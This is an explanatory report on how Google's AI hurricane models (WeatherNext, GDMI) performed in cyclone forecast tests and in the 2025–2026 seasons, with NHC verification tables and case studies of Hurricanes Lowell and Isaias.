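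This result may not apply to Google's direct cyclone predictions, which come from the storm maps and which Chalumeau and colleagues did not test. The other evidence on peak winds is consistent with it but more limited. Albany found that peaks were too low, although 商傳媒 does not specify which output the team used. *FAST-ML* (2026) compares a rival intensity model with Google's ensemble on a few hurricanes, and in several of them Google's ensemble-mean peak was further from the observed peak than the rival's. This is weak evidence, because the storms were few and the rival's developers wrote the paper. However, Wang and Chen (2026), in *TC-Next*, got lower average intensity errors than Google's direct predictions by combining the model's weather maps with satellite images, for western Pacific storms up to a day ahead.

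Some of the weakness comes from averaging. Suppose two members both forecast a peak of 130 knots, but a day apart. Each may be realistic, yet their mean never reaches 130, because one member is below its peak when the other is at its own. A forecaster who wants to know how strong a storm could become should look at the members as well as the mean.

Choosing storms because they became strong also makes forecasts look too weak. If a forecast correctly gives a 10 per cent chance of 140 knots and a 90 per cent chance of 90 knots, its mean is 95 knots. A researcher who studies only the storms that reached 140 knots will find that mean 45 knots too low every time.

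*AIFS-TC* (2026) describes a method for correcting the intensity forecasts of ECMWF's AI model, and compares the result with Google's forecasts and the NHC's official ones. For storms that intensified rapidly, all of the forecasts were too weak on average, including those by the NHC's human forecasters. The choice of storms may also explain some of the bias that Chalumeau and colleagues found, because they selected storms that reached hurricane strength. It can't explain all of the bias, since ENS forecast the same storms and came closer to the analysis.

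### Whether winds and pressures fit together

In the published reviews of the *Nature* paper by Alet and colleagues, one anonymous referee worried that the model might combine values in physically wrong ways, because Google's training scores each variable and grid point separately. The referee asked for evidence that variables change together realistically, that the maps contain the right amount of detail at each scale, and that long forecasts don't drift away from plausible weather. The referee was mostly satisfied after the revision.

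Chalumeau and colleagues tested part of this independently. In a real cyclone, stronger winds go with lower central pressure. For each member and forecast time, the researchers recorded the strongest wind and the lowest pressure around the storm. They replaced these values with ranks, from weakest to strongest wind and from lowest to highest pressure. The ranks would stay the same if a model made every wind 20 per cent too weak, so the test can show whether a model gets the relationship between wind and pressure right even if its wind speeds are wrong.

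A rank correlation of −1 would mean that lower pressure always came with stronger wind, and 0 would mean that the two had no consistent relationship. The correlation was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for ECMWF's analysis. WeatherNext 2 nearly matched GenCast, whose training method makes it learn whole weather maps at once. This is good evidence that scoring each variable separately works, at least for pressure and wind. But a model can have a strong rank correlation and still forecast the wrong wind for a given pressure.

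WeatherNext 2 did less well on fine detail. Its maps of wind and pressure had more small-scale variation than the analysis, and for pressure the excess grew with lead time. Some of this detail is probably noise. Google's researchers had already found faint honeycomb patterns in the model's humidity maps, which may or may not have the same cause.

### Missing forecasts and false alarms

*TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's direct cyclone predictions before the open release. It set up a public benchmark for forecasts up to five days ahead and tested several AI and physics-based models on the storms of 2023. None of the models had been trained on storms from that year. Google's tracks came directly from Weather Lab, under the label FNV3P2. The University of Lausanne led the project, which was mostly separate from the group behind the *Nature* paper, though one of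 the 16 authors works at CIRA.

Google's model had the lowest track errors at most lead times and largely outperformed the others on intensity. Gomez and colleagues scored ensembles more strictly than the *Nature* paper did, by averaging the members' individual errors instead of measuring the error of their mean. If one member puts a storm 100 km too far west and another puts it 100 km too far east, the average error is 100 km, but the mean position has no error. One of the *Nature* referees had objected that ensemble means have an unfair advantage over single forecasts, and these results suggest that Google's lead does not depend on that advantage.

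Gomez and colleagues scored each model on the cases it had forecast, rather than on a homogeneous set of cases that every model had forecast. With so many models, they argue, a homogeneous set would have been limited to the storms covered by the model with the most gaps. Because the scores cover different cases, a model that forecasts only the easier ones can look better than it is. Only ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, produced usable forecasts for more than half of the cases, so Google's model fell short of half. Gomez and colleagues think the main reason is that coarse models struggle to represent weak storms.

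A third way to deal with gaps is to fill them. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) presents a rival model, Pangu-Bayes, and tests it on 90 storms from 2023. Wherever a model had no forecast, the researchers substituted persistence, a simple forecast based on the storm's state at the start. With the gaps filled this way, Pangu-Bayes had substantially lower track errors than all the other models, including Google's. An advantage of this method is that missing forecasts affect a model's score. However, if Google's model had as many gaps here as in *TCBench*, a large share of the forecasts scored as Google's were persistence. The result may then depend more on how often each model produced a forecast than on how accurate its forecasts were.

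False alarms need similar care. Albany's finding that the model gave fewer false alarms of rapid intensification sounds like a clear advantage, but a model that seldom predicts rapid intensification will naturally give few false alarms. *TCBench* includes a measure that also counts misses, the critical success index:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose that 20 storms intensify rapidly. One model predicts rapid intensification in 10 storms and is right about 8, so it has 2 false alarms and 12 misses, and its CSI is 8/22, or 0.36. A second model predicts it in 30 storms and is right about 15, so it has 15 false alarms and 5 misses, and its CSI is 15/35, or 0.43. The second model scores higher despite having many more false alarms. Albany also found that WeatherNext underestimates peak strength, so its hit rate would be especially useful to know.

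In *TCBench*, most models had little or no skill at predicting rapid intensification. The two with the most meaningful skill were Google's model and a version of Huawei's Pangu-Weather with a statistical correction for intensity. Gomez and colleagues warn that their scores for corrected models are too favourable, partly because those models started from ERA5, which forecasters do not have in real time.

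None of these tests measures how often the model predicts a storm that never forms. Gomez and colleagues started from storms that already existed and left false alarms out of their scores. Chalumeau and colleagues selected storms that had occurred. A second *Nature* referee complained that the original manuscript discussed cyclone formation without evaluating it, and asked for at least one test of when and where the model predicts cyclones will form. The same referee pointed out that the abstract described forecasts up to 15 days ahead, while the text contained little evidence beyond five. Albany's reported results and *TCBench* also stop at five days. Chalumeau and colleagues did score all 15 days, but most of their storms had faded by the end.

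### Too little spread

Chalumeau and colleagues checked the spread of each ensemble with rank histograms. At every grid point around a storm, they counted how many of the 49 members had a weaker wind than the analysis. In a well-calibrated ensemble, all counts from 0 to 49 are equally common. If the wind in the analysis is too often weaker or stronger than in every member, the histogram is U-shaped and the ensemble is under-spread.

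WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both had U-shaped histograms at intermediate lead times, which means their ensembles had too little spread. The same was true for the strongest wind at each place over the whole forecast, which matters most for damage. The real wind was above every ensemble member more often than it was below them all. ENS had the opposite fault, with too much spread, so forecasters who have learned how far to trust its probabilities can't interpret those from WeatherNext 2 in the same way.

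Albany's finding that the probabilities were too narrow is consistent with this, and so is Google's own research. Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3's direct predictions of intensity and wind extent were generally more under-spread than WeatherNext 2's, so the problem extends beyond the weather maps. Too little spread is probably the best-supported criticism of these models, since three groups using different methods have found it somewhere in the WeatherNext family.

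WeatherNext 2 members that put the storm further from its true position also tended to have larger intensity errors. The link was moderate, but stronger for the AI models (a correlation of about 0.4 for wind) than for ENS (about 0.23). Members with equally good tracks still differed widely in their intensity errors, so a forecaster can't assume that the members with the best track so far also have the right winds.

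### Designing a fair test of the open weights

Anyone testing the released model should first choose weights whose training data ends before the storms being forecast. Only the set trained on data up to the end of 2022 is suitable for storms of 2023, but any of the three sets can be used for storms from 2025 onwards. All the models in the test should then forecast the same storms from the same starting times, and the results should include how many forecasts each model failed to produce.

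The model needs to be scored separately for each ocean. The *Nature* referee who asked about storm formation also wondered whether the model might apply patterns learned from the Atlantic, which has many well-observed storms, to the Indian Ocean, where they may not hold. Poor records can also make the model's scores worse in the Indian Ocean. Google used the wind speeds that US agencies report in IBTrACS, as did Gomez and Chalumeau with their colleagues, and the referee noted that these data are better in the Atlantic and East Pacific than elsewhere. A large intensity error in the Indian Ocean could therefore come partly from errors in the best track.

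Scores for separate oceans also need several seasons of data. In the 2025 test, WeatherNext 2 beat ENS in every ocean, but one of the oceans had only a single storm. Forecast positions from the same hurricane are not independent of one another, so even hundreds of them don't make up for having only one storm. For this reason, Chalumeau and colleagues resampled whole storms when they calculated the uncertainty of their wind and pressure correlations.

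A tester can check the spread of the tracks with a method from *TCBench*. For each forecast, the tester draws a circle around the ensemble mean that is just large enough to contain 70 per cent of the members. Over many forecasts, the real storm should be inside the circle about 70 per cent of the time. If it is inside only half the time, the ensemble is under-spread, and warning areas based on its members will be too small, even if the model has the lowest average track error.

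## Scoring the model's live forecasts in the 2026 season

A live forecast is a stricter test than a rerun of a past storm, because the storm can't be in the training data and nobody can choose the cases afterwards. The 2026 season was the second in which the NHC received Google's live forecasts. James Franklin, the retired NHC chief forecaster who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, scored the season's forecasts up to 6 September. GDMI, the mean of Google's ensemble, had the lowest track errors in the comparison and beat the NHC's official forecast by up to 30 per cent at five days. Google produced these forecasts itself, so the scores do not test the released weights directly.

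### How forecasters score a live forecast

The NHC measures track error as the distance, in nautical miles (1.85 km each), between a storm's forecast position and its actual centre at that time. For a forecast that starts at 12:00 UTC on Monday, it compares the 72-hour position with the storm's centre at 12:00 UTC on Thursday. Under the rules in the NHC's audit, by Cangialosi and colleagues, a forecast counts only if the system was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both at the start and at the time the forecast describes. If the storm dissipates on Wednesday, the Thursday forecast is not counted. Longer lead times therefore have fewer cases, all from storms that lasted long enough to be scored. The audit's main comparison of Atlantic track forecasts for 2025 has 193 cases at 12 hours and 59 at five days.

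A homogeneous comparison covers only the cases that every model forecast, so one model that was often unavailable could greatly shrink the sample. The NHC therefore leaves out any model that was available less than two-thirds of the time.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that over the same set of five-day forecasts the official error averages 200 nautical miles and GDMI's averages 140. The improvement is

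100 × (200 − 140) / 200 = 30 per cent

or about 110 km. Errors of 20 and 14 nautical miles at 12 hours would also make a 30 per cent improvement, but the difference would be only 11 km.

Scores published during a season are preliminary because they rely on the positions and strengths that forecasters estimated at the time, before the best track was available. The NHC's later review of a storm can change whether it counts as a tropical cyclone. In late 2025, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, counted 246 official Atlantic forecasts so far that year. The count in the final audit, which excludes forecasts for systems that analysts later reclassified, was 240.

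Error figures can also change. On 31 October 2025, according to the technology site TechSpot, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami put GDMI's five-day Atlantic error at 165 nautical miles; in the final audit it was 173. The two figures may cover slightly different forecasts, so revised positions may not explain the whole change. But the 8-nautical-mile change is larger than the final five-day gap between GDMI and the official forecast, which was less than 5 nautical miles.

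### Many forecasts of one storm

A hurricane that lasts eight days receives more than 30 official forecasts, 13 of which can be scored at a lead time of five days. Those 13 are much weaker evidence than forecasts of 13 different storms, because two five-day forecasts issued six hours apart cover 114 of the same hours. If a model run misrepresents the area of high pressure steering the storm, the next run will probably have a similar error, and accurate forecasts can repeat in the same way.

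One storm can therefore change a whole season's average. The 2025 Atlantic season had 13 named storms, and Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that Hurricane Melissa alone raised the season's track errors for the GFS, the main American global model, by roughly 20 to 30 per cent in forecasts four to seven days ahead.

Pooling forecasts can also hide which model did better on most storms. Suppose one long-lived hurricane supplies 20 forecasts, and model A beats model B by 60 nautical miles on each. Four shorter storms supply five forecasts each, and A is 10 nautical miles worse on every one. Over all 40 forecasts, A averages 25 nautical miles better, although it did worse on four of the five storms. If each storm counts equally, A's average advantage falls to 4 nautical miles. Published season tallies usually pool forecasts, so readers need to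 know how many storms supplied them.

### Franklin's tallies for 2026

Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at a Miami television station, published the September tally in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The tally combines the Atlantic, the eastern Pacific and the central Pacific. GDMI's track forecasts beat both the official forecast and the consensus aid HCCA most clearly at four and five days.

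GDMI's intensity forecasts were roughly as accurate as the official forecast and did well against the American HAFS models. HCCA had the lowest intensity errors. The NHC had planned to review before the season which models go into its consensus aids. If it added GDMI to HCCA, Google's model contributed to HCCA's low errors.

Comparing GDMI with the official forecast is unusual because the official forecasters can consult GDMI first. The track result means that their tracks would have been more accurate on average if they had copied GDMI's. They had reasons not to, including wanting to keep the forecast steady from one issue to the next.

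Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reported from Franklin's updated figures that GDMI was still beating the official track forecast in mid-October, in both the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. By then the Atlantic had had its first hurricane of the season, Isaias. The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, described similar results for that storm in an interview for *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). He said Google's model was the most accurate on track but less accurate than the NHC's own forecast on intensity.

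No end-of-season tally seems to have appeared by early December. Lowry's daily newsletter, which had carried Franklin's figures, stopped routine publication with its 29 October issue, *2026 Atlantic Hurricane Season Entering Its Quiet Final Stretch*. Lowry (2026) noted there that about 95 per cent of a typical Atlantic season's activity is over by the end of October. A final Atlantic tally is therefore unlikely to differ much from the mid-October one.

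### The official results for 2025

The NHC's audit of 2025 is the only official full-season record of GDMI so far, and it keeps the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific apart. These are the average track errors in nautical miles:

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, GDMI | East Pacific, official | East Pacific, GDMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
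| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that GDMI "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" understates the result, since GDMI's errors were 15 to 18 per cent lower from 24 to 72 hours. The word makes more sense for skill, which is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline. At 72 hours the baseline's error was 293.5 nautical miles, and the official forecast had a skill of 72 per cent and GDMI 77 per cent. That difference of five percentage points looks small on a chart of skill but corresponds to 15 nautical miles.

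GDMI's advantage over the official forecast came at different lead times in the two oceans. In the Atlantic, it had almost disappeared by four days, and at five days GDMI was slightly worse. In the eastern Pacific, GDMI had no advantage at one day, but its errors were 27 per cent lower at four days and 22 per cent lower at five.

Intensity was closer in the Atlantic and clearly worse for GDMI in the eastern Pacific. The average errors in knots were:

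| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, GDMI | East Pacific, official | East Pacific, GDMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 48 hours | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 72 hours | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 96 hours | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 120 hours | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

Some press accounts were more favourable than these figures. In the final audit, GDMI beat the official Atlantic intensity forecast at only three of eight lead times (36, 48 and 60 hours) and tied at 72 hours, but Local 10 reported that it had done so at most lead times. An earlier Local 10 article, based on Franklin's preliminary analysis, called GDMI the top model for track and intensity in both oceans. It was the top model for Pacific track, but its Pacific intensity errors were larger than those of HCCA and the official forecast at every lead time.

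Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official forecasts detected more episodes of rapid intensification in the Atlantic in 2025, and had a higher critical success index, than any model. GDMI performed about as well as the older regional model HWRF.

Those figures come from scoring each forecast as a yes or no. Mark DeMaria, who also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, scored the probabilities from Google's ensemble with a measure based on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a 40 per cent forecast scores 0.36 if the storm intensifies rapidly and 0.16 if it doesn't. According to Local 10, Google's ensemble was the best of the models at two to three days but performed poorly at shorter lead times. Google replaced the tracker late in that season, so these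 results may not apply to the later system.

### A season mostly in the Pacific

The 2026 season was quiet in the Atlantic and active in the eastern Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), from the NHC's parent agency, counts ten named storms in the Atlantic, one of which became a hurricane, compared with averages of 14 named storms and seven hurricanes. It attributes this to a very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes and favour Pacific ones. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) gives preliminary NOAA figures of 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. Eight of those hurricanes were major (winds of at least 111 mph), twice the usual number.

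The eastern and central Pacific together also set a record for accumulated cyclone energy, at 359.5, up from the previous record of 318. This measure sums the square of each storm's peak wind every six hours, so it rises with both strength and duration. Long-lived storms account for the most five-day forecasts, so the Pacific has extra weight when forecasts from all basins are scored together.

Isaias became a hurricane on 7 October, a month after Franklin's September tally ended. Every hurricane in that tally was therefore in the Pacific, and its Atlantic storms were all below hurricane strength.

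This affects how much progress the 30 per cent figure represents. Across both oceans, weighted by number of forecasts, GDMI's five-day track errors in the 2025 audit were only 6 per cent below the official ones. Much of the rise from 6 to 30 per cent may come from where the storms were, because GDMI already had a 22 per cent advantage in the eastern Pacific in 2025. The 2026 tally is good evidence that GDMI's long-range advantage in the Pacific lasted for a second season, but much weaker evidence that GDMI now beats the NHC at five days in the Atlantic, which it failed to do in 2025.

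In the eastern Pacific in 2025, GDMI's intensity errors were 8 to 27 per cent larger than the official ones, depending on lead time, so matching the official intensity forecast in a mostly Pacific sample would be a clear gain. Google's new tracker could be one reason for it. The storms may also have been harder for the official forecasters to predict this year. The final errors for each ocean will help to separate the two explanations.

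### ECMWF's AI model

GDMI led the other public models included in Franklin's September comparison, but Local 10 noted that the comparison left out ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI model, AIFS. The omission of AIFS is important because both it and GDMI had lower track errors than the official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific in 2025, according to an analysis by Franklin and DeMaria that Local 10 published.

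AIFS had no skill in forecasting tropical cyclone intensity in 2025. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) puts its average bias that year at almost −29 knots worldwide. With an error of that size, a 110-knot major hurricane would be forecast as an 81-knot Category 1 storm.

A coarse grid is part of the cause, and so is training on past weather data in which cyclones are too weak. Another part is that AIFS learned to minimise squared error, which favours forecasts that average over the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm with a central pressure of 950 hPa is equally likely to be over either of two islands, and the pressure at the other island will be 1,000 hPa. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 975 hPa at both islands, which describes two weak storms instead of one strong one.

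Training over several forecast steps at once makes this worse. The longer the forecast, the less certain the storm's position, and the more a network gains by smoothing. To measure the effect, Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, trained three versions of a model close to AIFS and tested them on the storms of 2022 to 2024:

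- The version trained only on past weather, one step at a time, had track errors similar to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, but its storms were too weak from 12 hours onwards.
- With further training on operational analyses over sequences of up to 72 hours, as in AIFS itself, tracks improved substantially but storms remained far too weak.
- With the same further training but only one step at a time, the model kept most of the track improvement and beat the physics-based model on central pressure beyond 36 hours.

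Cyclone Mocha's observed central pressure in 2023 was 944 hPa. In four-day forecasts, the version given further training on single steps predicted 946 hPa, the physics-based model 959 and the version trained on long sequences 971. Dropping the long sequences would make ECMWF's general weather forecasts less accurate. Google also trained its networks over several steps, but it trained them on recorded storm intensities as well.

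On 3 August 2026, ECMWF described a remedy that corrects the intensity in AIFS forecasts after they are produced, without changing AIFS itself. One part of the correction uses decision trees to find patterns in summary values such as the predicted track and intensity. Another uses a neural network to analyse maps of the atmosphere around the storm. Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained both on storms from 2016 to 2024, giving extra weight to rapid intensification, and tested them on storms from 2025.

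The correction reduced the bias from about −29 to −2 knots and cut the average error by a factor of three, to about 11 knots. The original error must have been about 33 knots, nearly all of it in one direction, which helps to explain why such a simple method works. The corrected wind speed forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from Google's. For rapidly intensifying storms, the error fell from about 70 knots to 23, similar to that of other leading AI forecasts.

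However, this test used past storms, while GDMI's record comes from live forecasts. In August, ECMWF had not yet put the correction, still a prototype, into real-time use. Its first version was built for AIFS's single forecast, and Local 10 advised readers to stay wary of forecasts of low intensity from the AI ensemble for the rest of the season.

### The version behind GDMI and the next official report

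Published accounts of the 2026 season do not seem to identify which Google model supplied GDMI. Several versions were running at once, and in September Weather Lab was showing a 64-member WeatherNext 3 ensemble that Local 10 described as experimental. Google announced that model only days before Franklin's tally ended, so most of the forecasts more likely came from WeatherNext 2 or WeatherNext Cyclones. Those two perform almost identically on storms, but a switch to WeatherNext 3 later in the season would mix two different systems in one score.

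HurriLab, a weather company in North Carolina, scored the ensemble forecasts for Isaias with the fair energy score, which extends the idea behind CRPS to positions on a map. Lowry reports that all of Google's current versions nearly tied for first place, followed by the AI ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, is the former NHC science officer and co-authored the *Nature* paper.

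Google's move from 50 to as many as 1,000 members probably improved GDMI's accuracy only slightly, because averaging 50 members already removes most of the random noise. If the members' positions at five days have a standard deviation of 150 nautical miles in each direction, the random error in their mean is 150/√50, or about 21 nautical miles, with 50 members and about 5 with 1,000. Because independent errors combine as squares, removing most of that remaining noise would reduce a typical error of 140 nautical miles by only one or two per cent.

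The official results should arrive in spring 2027. The NHC published a short preview of its 2025 results near the end of that season and the full audit on 30 March 2026, after analysts had finalized the best tracks. If the next audit has the same format, it will give GDMI's errors separately for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, with the number of forecasts at each lead time. Its figures may not match Franklin's tally even after the corrections, because the 2025 audit did not cover the central Pacific, where Hawaii spent a record 228 hours under storm watches or warnings in 2026.

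## Using the model in official US hurricane forecasts

NHC forecasters kept reading GDMI from Google's live feed after the August release. They mentioned it by name in their published discussions of Hurricanes Lowell and Isaias in September and October 2026. These discussions are the clearest record of how the model affects an official track and the warnings that depend on it.

### A forecast cycle with GDMI

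Philippe Papin, an NHC hurricane specialist, wrote the forecast for Isaias published at 4 a.m. Central time (09:00 UTC) on 8 October. He had three hours, because the forecast cycle had begun at 06:00 UTC.

Google's model runs every six hours. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026), a list of the guidance its forecasters use, gives the ensemble mean two labels, GDMN and GDMI. By the centre's usual naming, GDMN is the mean as the model produced it, and GDMI is the version adjusted for the current forecast cycle. For a forecast at 06:00, GDMI is normally the mean from the 00:00 run, shifted to match the storm's observed position and strength. The winds that steer the storm still come from the older run.

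A forecaster often has newer information than the analysis used to start a model run. Just after the NHC issued its previous forecast for Isaias at 03:00 UTC, an Air Force Reserve aircraft dropped an instrument into the storm and measured winds strong enough to make it a hurricane. A second aircraft then found that the storm was still strengthening. ECMWF's 00:00 analysis includes observations only up to about 03:00, so a model run from it would not have included these measurements.

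GDMI also depends on forecasters' judgment, because the adjustment uses their estimate of the storm's current state. For Lowell on 6 September, aircraft data supported winds of about 100 knots. But the aircraft had not fully sampled the eastern side, where the strongest winds might have been, and satellite estimates were higher, so Papin kept the estimate at 105 knots. Dan Brown, who heads the centre's operations division, cites this kind of work as a reason specialists are still needed. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, he said that an algorithm can show the probability of a track but doesn't analyse live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's structure.

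The forecaster then compares GDMI with the other guidance and the previous official forecast, and decides how much weight to give each. Norcross recalled in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of 2025 nobody knew how much weight to give GDMI. By October 2026 the centre had more than a year of scores, and Papin wrote that GDMI and HCCA had been its best guidance of the year for storm tracks.

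Agreement among AI models is weaker evidence than it may appear, because all seven AI forecasts the NHC lists, three of them from Google, come from models trained at least partly on ERA5. If ERA5 misrepresents some feature of the atmosphere, they could all make the same mistake. Agreement between an AI model and a physics-based one is more reassuring, because the two kinds of model tend to make different errors. Hogsett makes this argument in the National Weather Service interview, where he calls the two kinds complementary.

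### Which consensus aids include GDMI

Brown told AFP that the NHC had added Google's model to "some" of its track and intensity consensus aids in 2026. The centre's list, updated on 1 June, shows which ones:

| Aid | Forecasts | Method | Listed inputs | Includes GDMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVCN | Track | Simple average | 6 | Yes |
| IVCN | Intensity | Simple average | 8 | Yes |
| RVCN | Wind radii | Average of several models, with the starting winds corrected | 7 | Yes |
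| HCCA | Track and intensity | Weighted by past performance and corrected for bias | 11 | No |

The TVCN consensus, called TVCA in the Atlantic and TVCE in the Pacific, is a simple average. When all six of its inputs are available, Google's model, GDMI, has a weight of one-sixth. If the other five models agree on a position and GDMI is 60 miles east of it, the consensus moves only 10 miles east. Forecasters can give GDMI more weight than the average does if it has been the best model all season, but they can easily count it twice. For example, an even split between GDMI and TVCN gives GDMI half the weight directly and another twelfth through TVCN, or 58 per cent in all.

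HCCA weights its inputs by performance, but all 11 inputs on its June list are physics-based or statistical models. If that list still applied later in the season, no Google model contributed to HCCA's low intensity errors in 2026.

If GDMI is not one of HCCA's input models, agreement between the two would be more meaningful, since HCCA would not simply be repeating Google's forecast. For Isaias, however, the physics-based models were too far west, while HCCA was further east, close to GDMI. HCCA's bias correction could have moved its track east of its inputs, or the NHC may have changed the inputs after June. The published list of inputs doesn't show which explanation is right.

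The same list describes GDMI as the mean of 50 members, although Google had enlarged its live ensemble to as many as 1,000 for the 2026 season. Either the centre was still using a 50-member version in June or it had not updated the description.

### Why the official track moves gradually

When a new model run shifts a hurricane's track, NHC forecasters usually move the official track part of the way and wait to see whether later runs confirm the shift. One run can put a hurricane 80 miles east of where the previous run had it, and the next can move it most of the way back. If the official forecast followed every change, a county might start an evacuation in the morning and call it off in the evening. Local 10 reports that the centre knows it loses some accuracy by moving the track gradually. When a shift turns out to be real, the official track takes longer to catch up.

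The NHC measures consistency by how much a forecast changes from one cycle to the next. In the audit by Cangialosi and colleagues, the official forecasts for 2023–2025 were more consistent at four and five days than HCCA and the main American, European and British global models, and also had lower errors. TVCN was about as accurate as the official forecast but less consistent. The comparison does not include Google's model, GDMI, which had been available for only part of one season, so it cannot show whether GDMI is more consistent than the official forecast.

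### Hurricane Lowell

Hurricane Lowell is the best-documented case of GDMI's forecasts changing from run to run. In early September it was moving west-northwest past Hawaii, and the danger to the islands depended on when and how sharply it turned north. On the evening of Thursday 3 September, forecasters expected its centre to be west of Niʻihau, one of the state's westernmost islands, by Monday afternoon, but warned that it was too soon to know the exact track (Big Island Now, *Lowell forecast to be west of Niʻihau by Monday afternoon*, 2026).

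By Saturday evening, Kauaʻi and Niʻihau were under a Tropical Storm Watch. Maui Now's *Lowell forecast to make turn north on Sunday* (2026) reported that the Hurricane Watch then covered only part of a marine reserve further northwest.

On Sunday the guidance moved east again. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Lowell Discussion Number 44* (2026), issued at 5 p.m. Hawaii time, Papin placed GDMI, HCCA and the HAFS regional models on the eastern side of the guidance. He moved the official track "a little more eastward". He also issued a Hurricane Watch for Kauaʻi and Niʻihau because the guidance had shifted and Lowell's winds were expected to reach further on its eastern side, towards the islands.

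The NHC normally issues watches about 48 hours before tropical-storm-force winds arrive. Forecasters expected those winds in Kauaʻi County from Monday afternoon, so the Tropical Storm Watch came about two days ahead, but the Hurricane Watch came only about one day ahead. Residents already knew that a storm was coming, but they had about half the usual notice that it might bring hurricane conditions.

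Gerard (2026) reported in *Hurricane Lowell likely to cause significant impacts to western Hawaiian Islands* that on Monday morning forecasters still expected Lowell's centre to pass just west of Niʻihau. The storm then sideswiped Kauaʻi and Niʻihau. In an analysis published by Local 10, James Franklin found that GDMI's track errors for Lowell were substantially lower than those of the official forecast or any other model he compared. But when he plotted successive forecasts of Lowell's position at its closest approach, GDMI's jumped back and forth before settling on an eastward trend over the weekend. The official forecasts moved east more steadily, and Franklin judged that they had "homed in" on the right track sooner and were more consistent about timing.

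It may seem impossible for GDMI to have had the lowest errors and still have settled later. A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a storm will pass 100 miles east of a reference point, and a model and a forecaster each make five predictions of that distance:

| Forecast | Model | Model's error | Official | Official error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
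| 3 | 110 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The model's average error is 24 miles, compared with 31 for the official forecast. But the official error stays within 20 miles from the third forecast onwards, while the model's does so only from the fifth. An emergency manager who had to decide after the fourth forecast would have done better with the official one. The model's first forecast was nearly right, but the manager could not have known that at the time because its second was so different.

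Averaging 50 members cancels most of their random differences, so chance probably accounts for only a small part of the jumps in GDMI. Larger jumps are more likely to come from changes in the ECMWF analysis, which all the members share, so a larger ensemble would not remove them.

Franklin's view that the official forecast settled sooner is a cautiously worded expert reading of a plot for one storm. NHC forecasters could also see GDMI as they moved their track, so their steady shift east was partly a smoothed response to Google's model. Lowell is therefore evidence that forecasters can improve on GDMI's timing and consistency when they can see its forecasts, but not that they would have done as well without them.

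### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias began as a tropical depression in the southern Gulf on Tuesday 6 October and reached Florida on Friday evening. According to eNCA, Google's model had indicated a full week before Isaias formed that a cyclone might develop. That is impressive, but one success doesn't show how often the model predicts storms that never form.

At 4 p.m. Central time on Tuesday, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026) forecast that the depression would approach the northern Gulf Coast on Friday. There were no watches or warnings yet. *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf* (Klos, 2026) described the center's initial landfall forecast as anywhere between New Orleans and Panama City Beach, roughly 250 miles of coast. *Tropical Depression 9 likely to threaten the central or eastern Gulf Coast* (Lanza, 2026) focused on the narrower stretch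 from Biloxi, Mississippi, to Destin, Florida.

The physics-based models predicted a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore in Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted a stronger, faster one that would reach Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. Meszaros reports that Google's model predicted landfall in the western Panhandle from the start.

On Wednesday 7 October the NHC moved its forecast track east. According to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), the 11 a.m. Eastern forecast was still west of both GDMI and HCCA. With that forecast, forecasters issued the first wind and storm surge watches, citing the stronger and faster forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance. By 11 p.m. they were issuing warnings, and they still gave GDMI and HCCA more weight than the other models in their track forecast.

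Early on Thursday, Papin explained the reasoning in detail in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026). High pressure east of the Bahamas was building westward and strengthening the flow from the south over the eastern Gulf. A trough of low pressure along the northern Gulf coast was about to deepen over east Texas. Together they would turn Isaias northeast and then north. The physics-based and AI models still differed on how far west the storm would track. Papin kept the official track close to the previous one and continued to rely on GDMI and HCCA.

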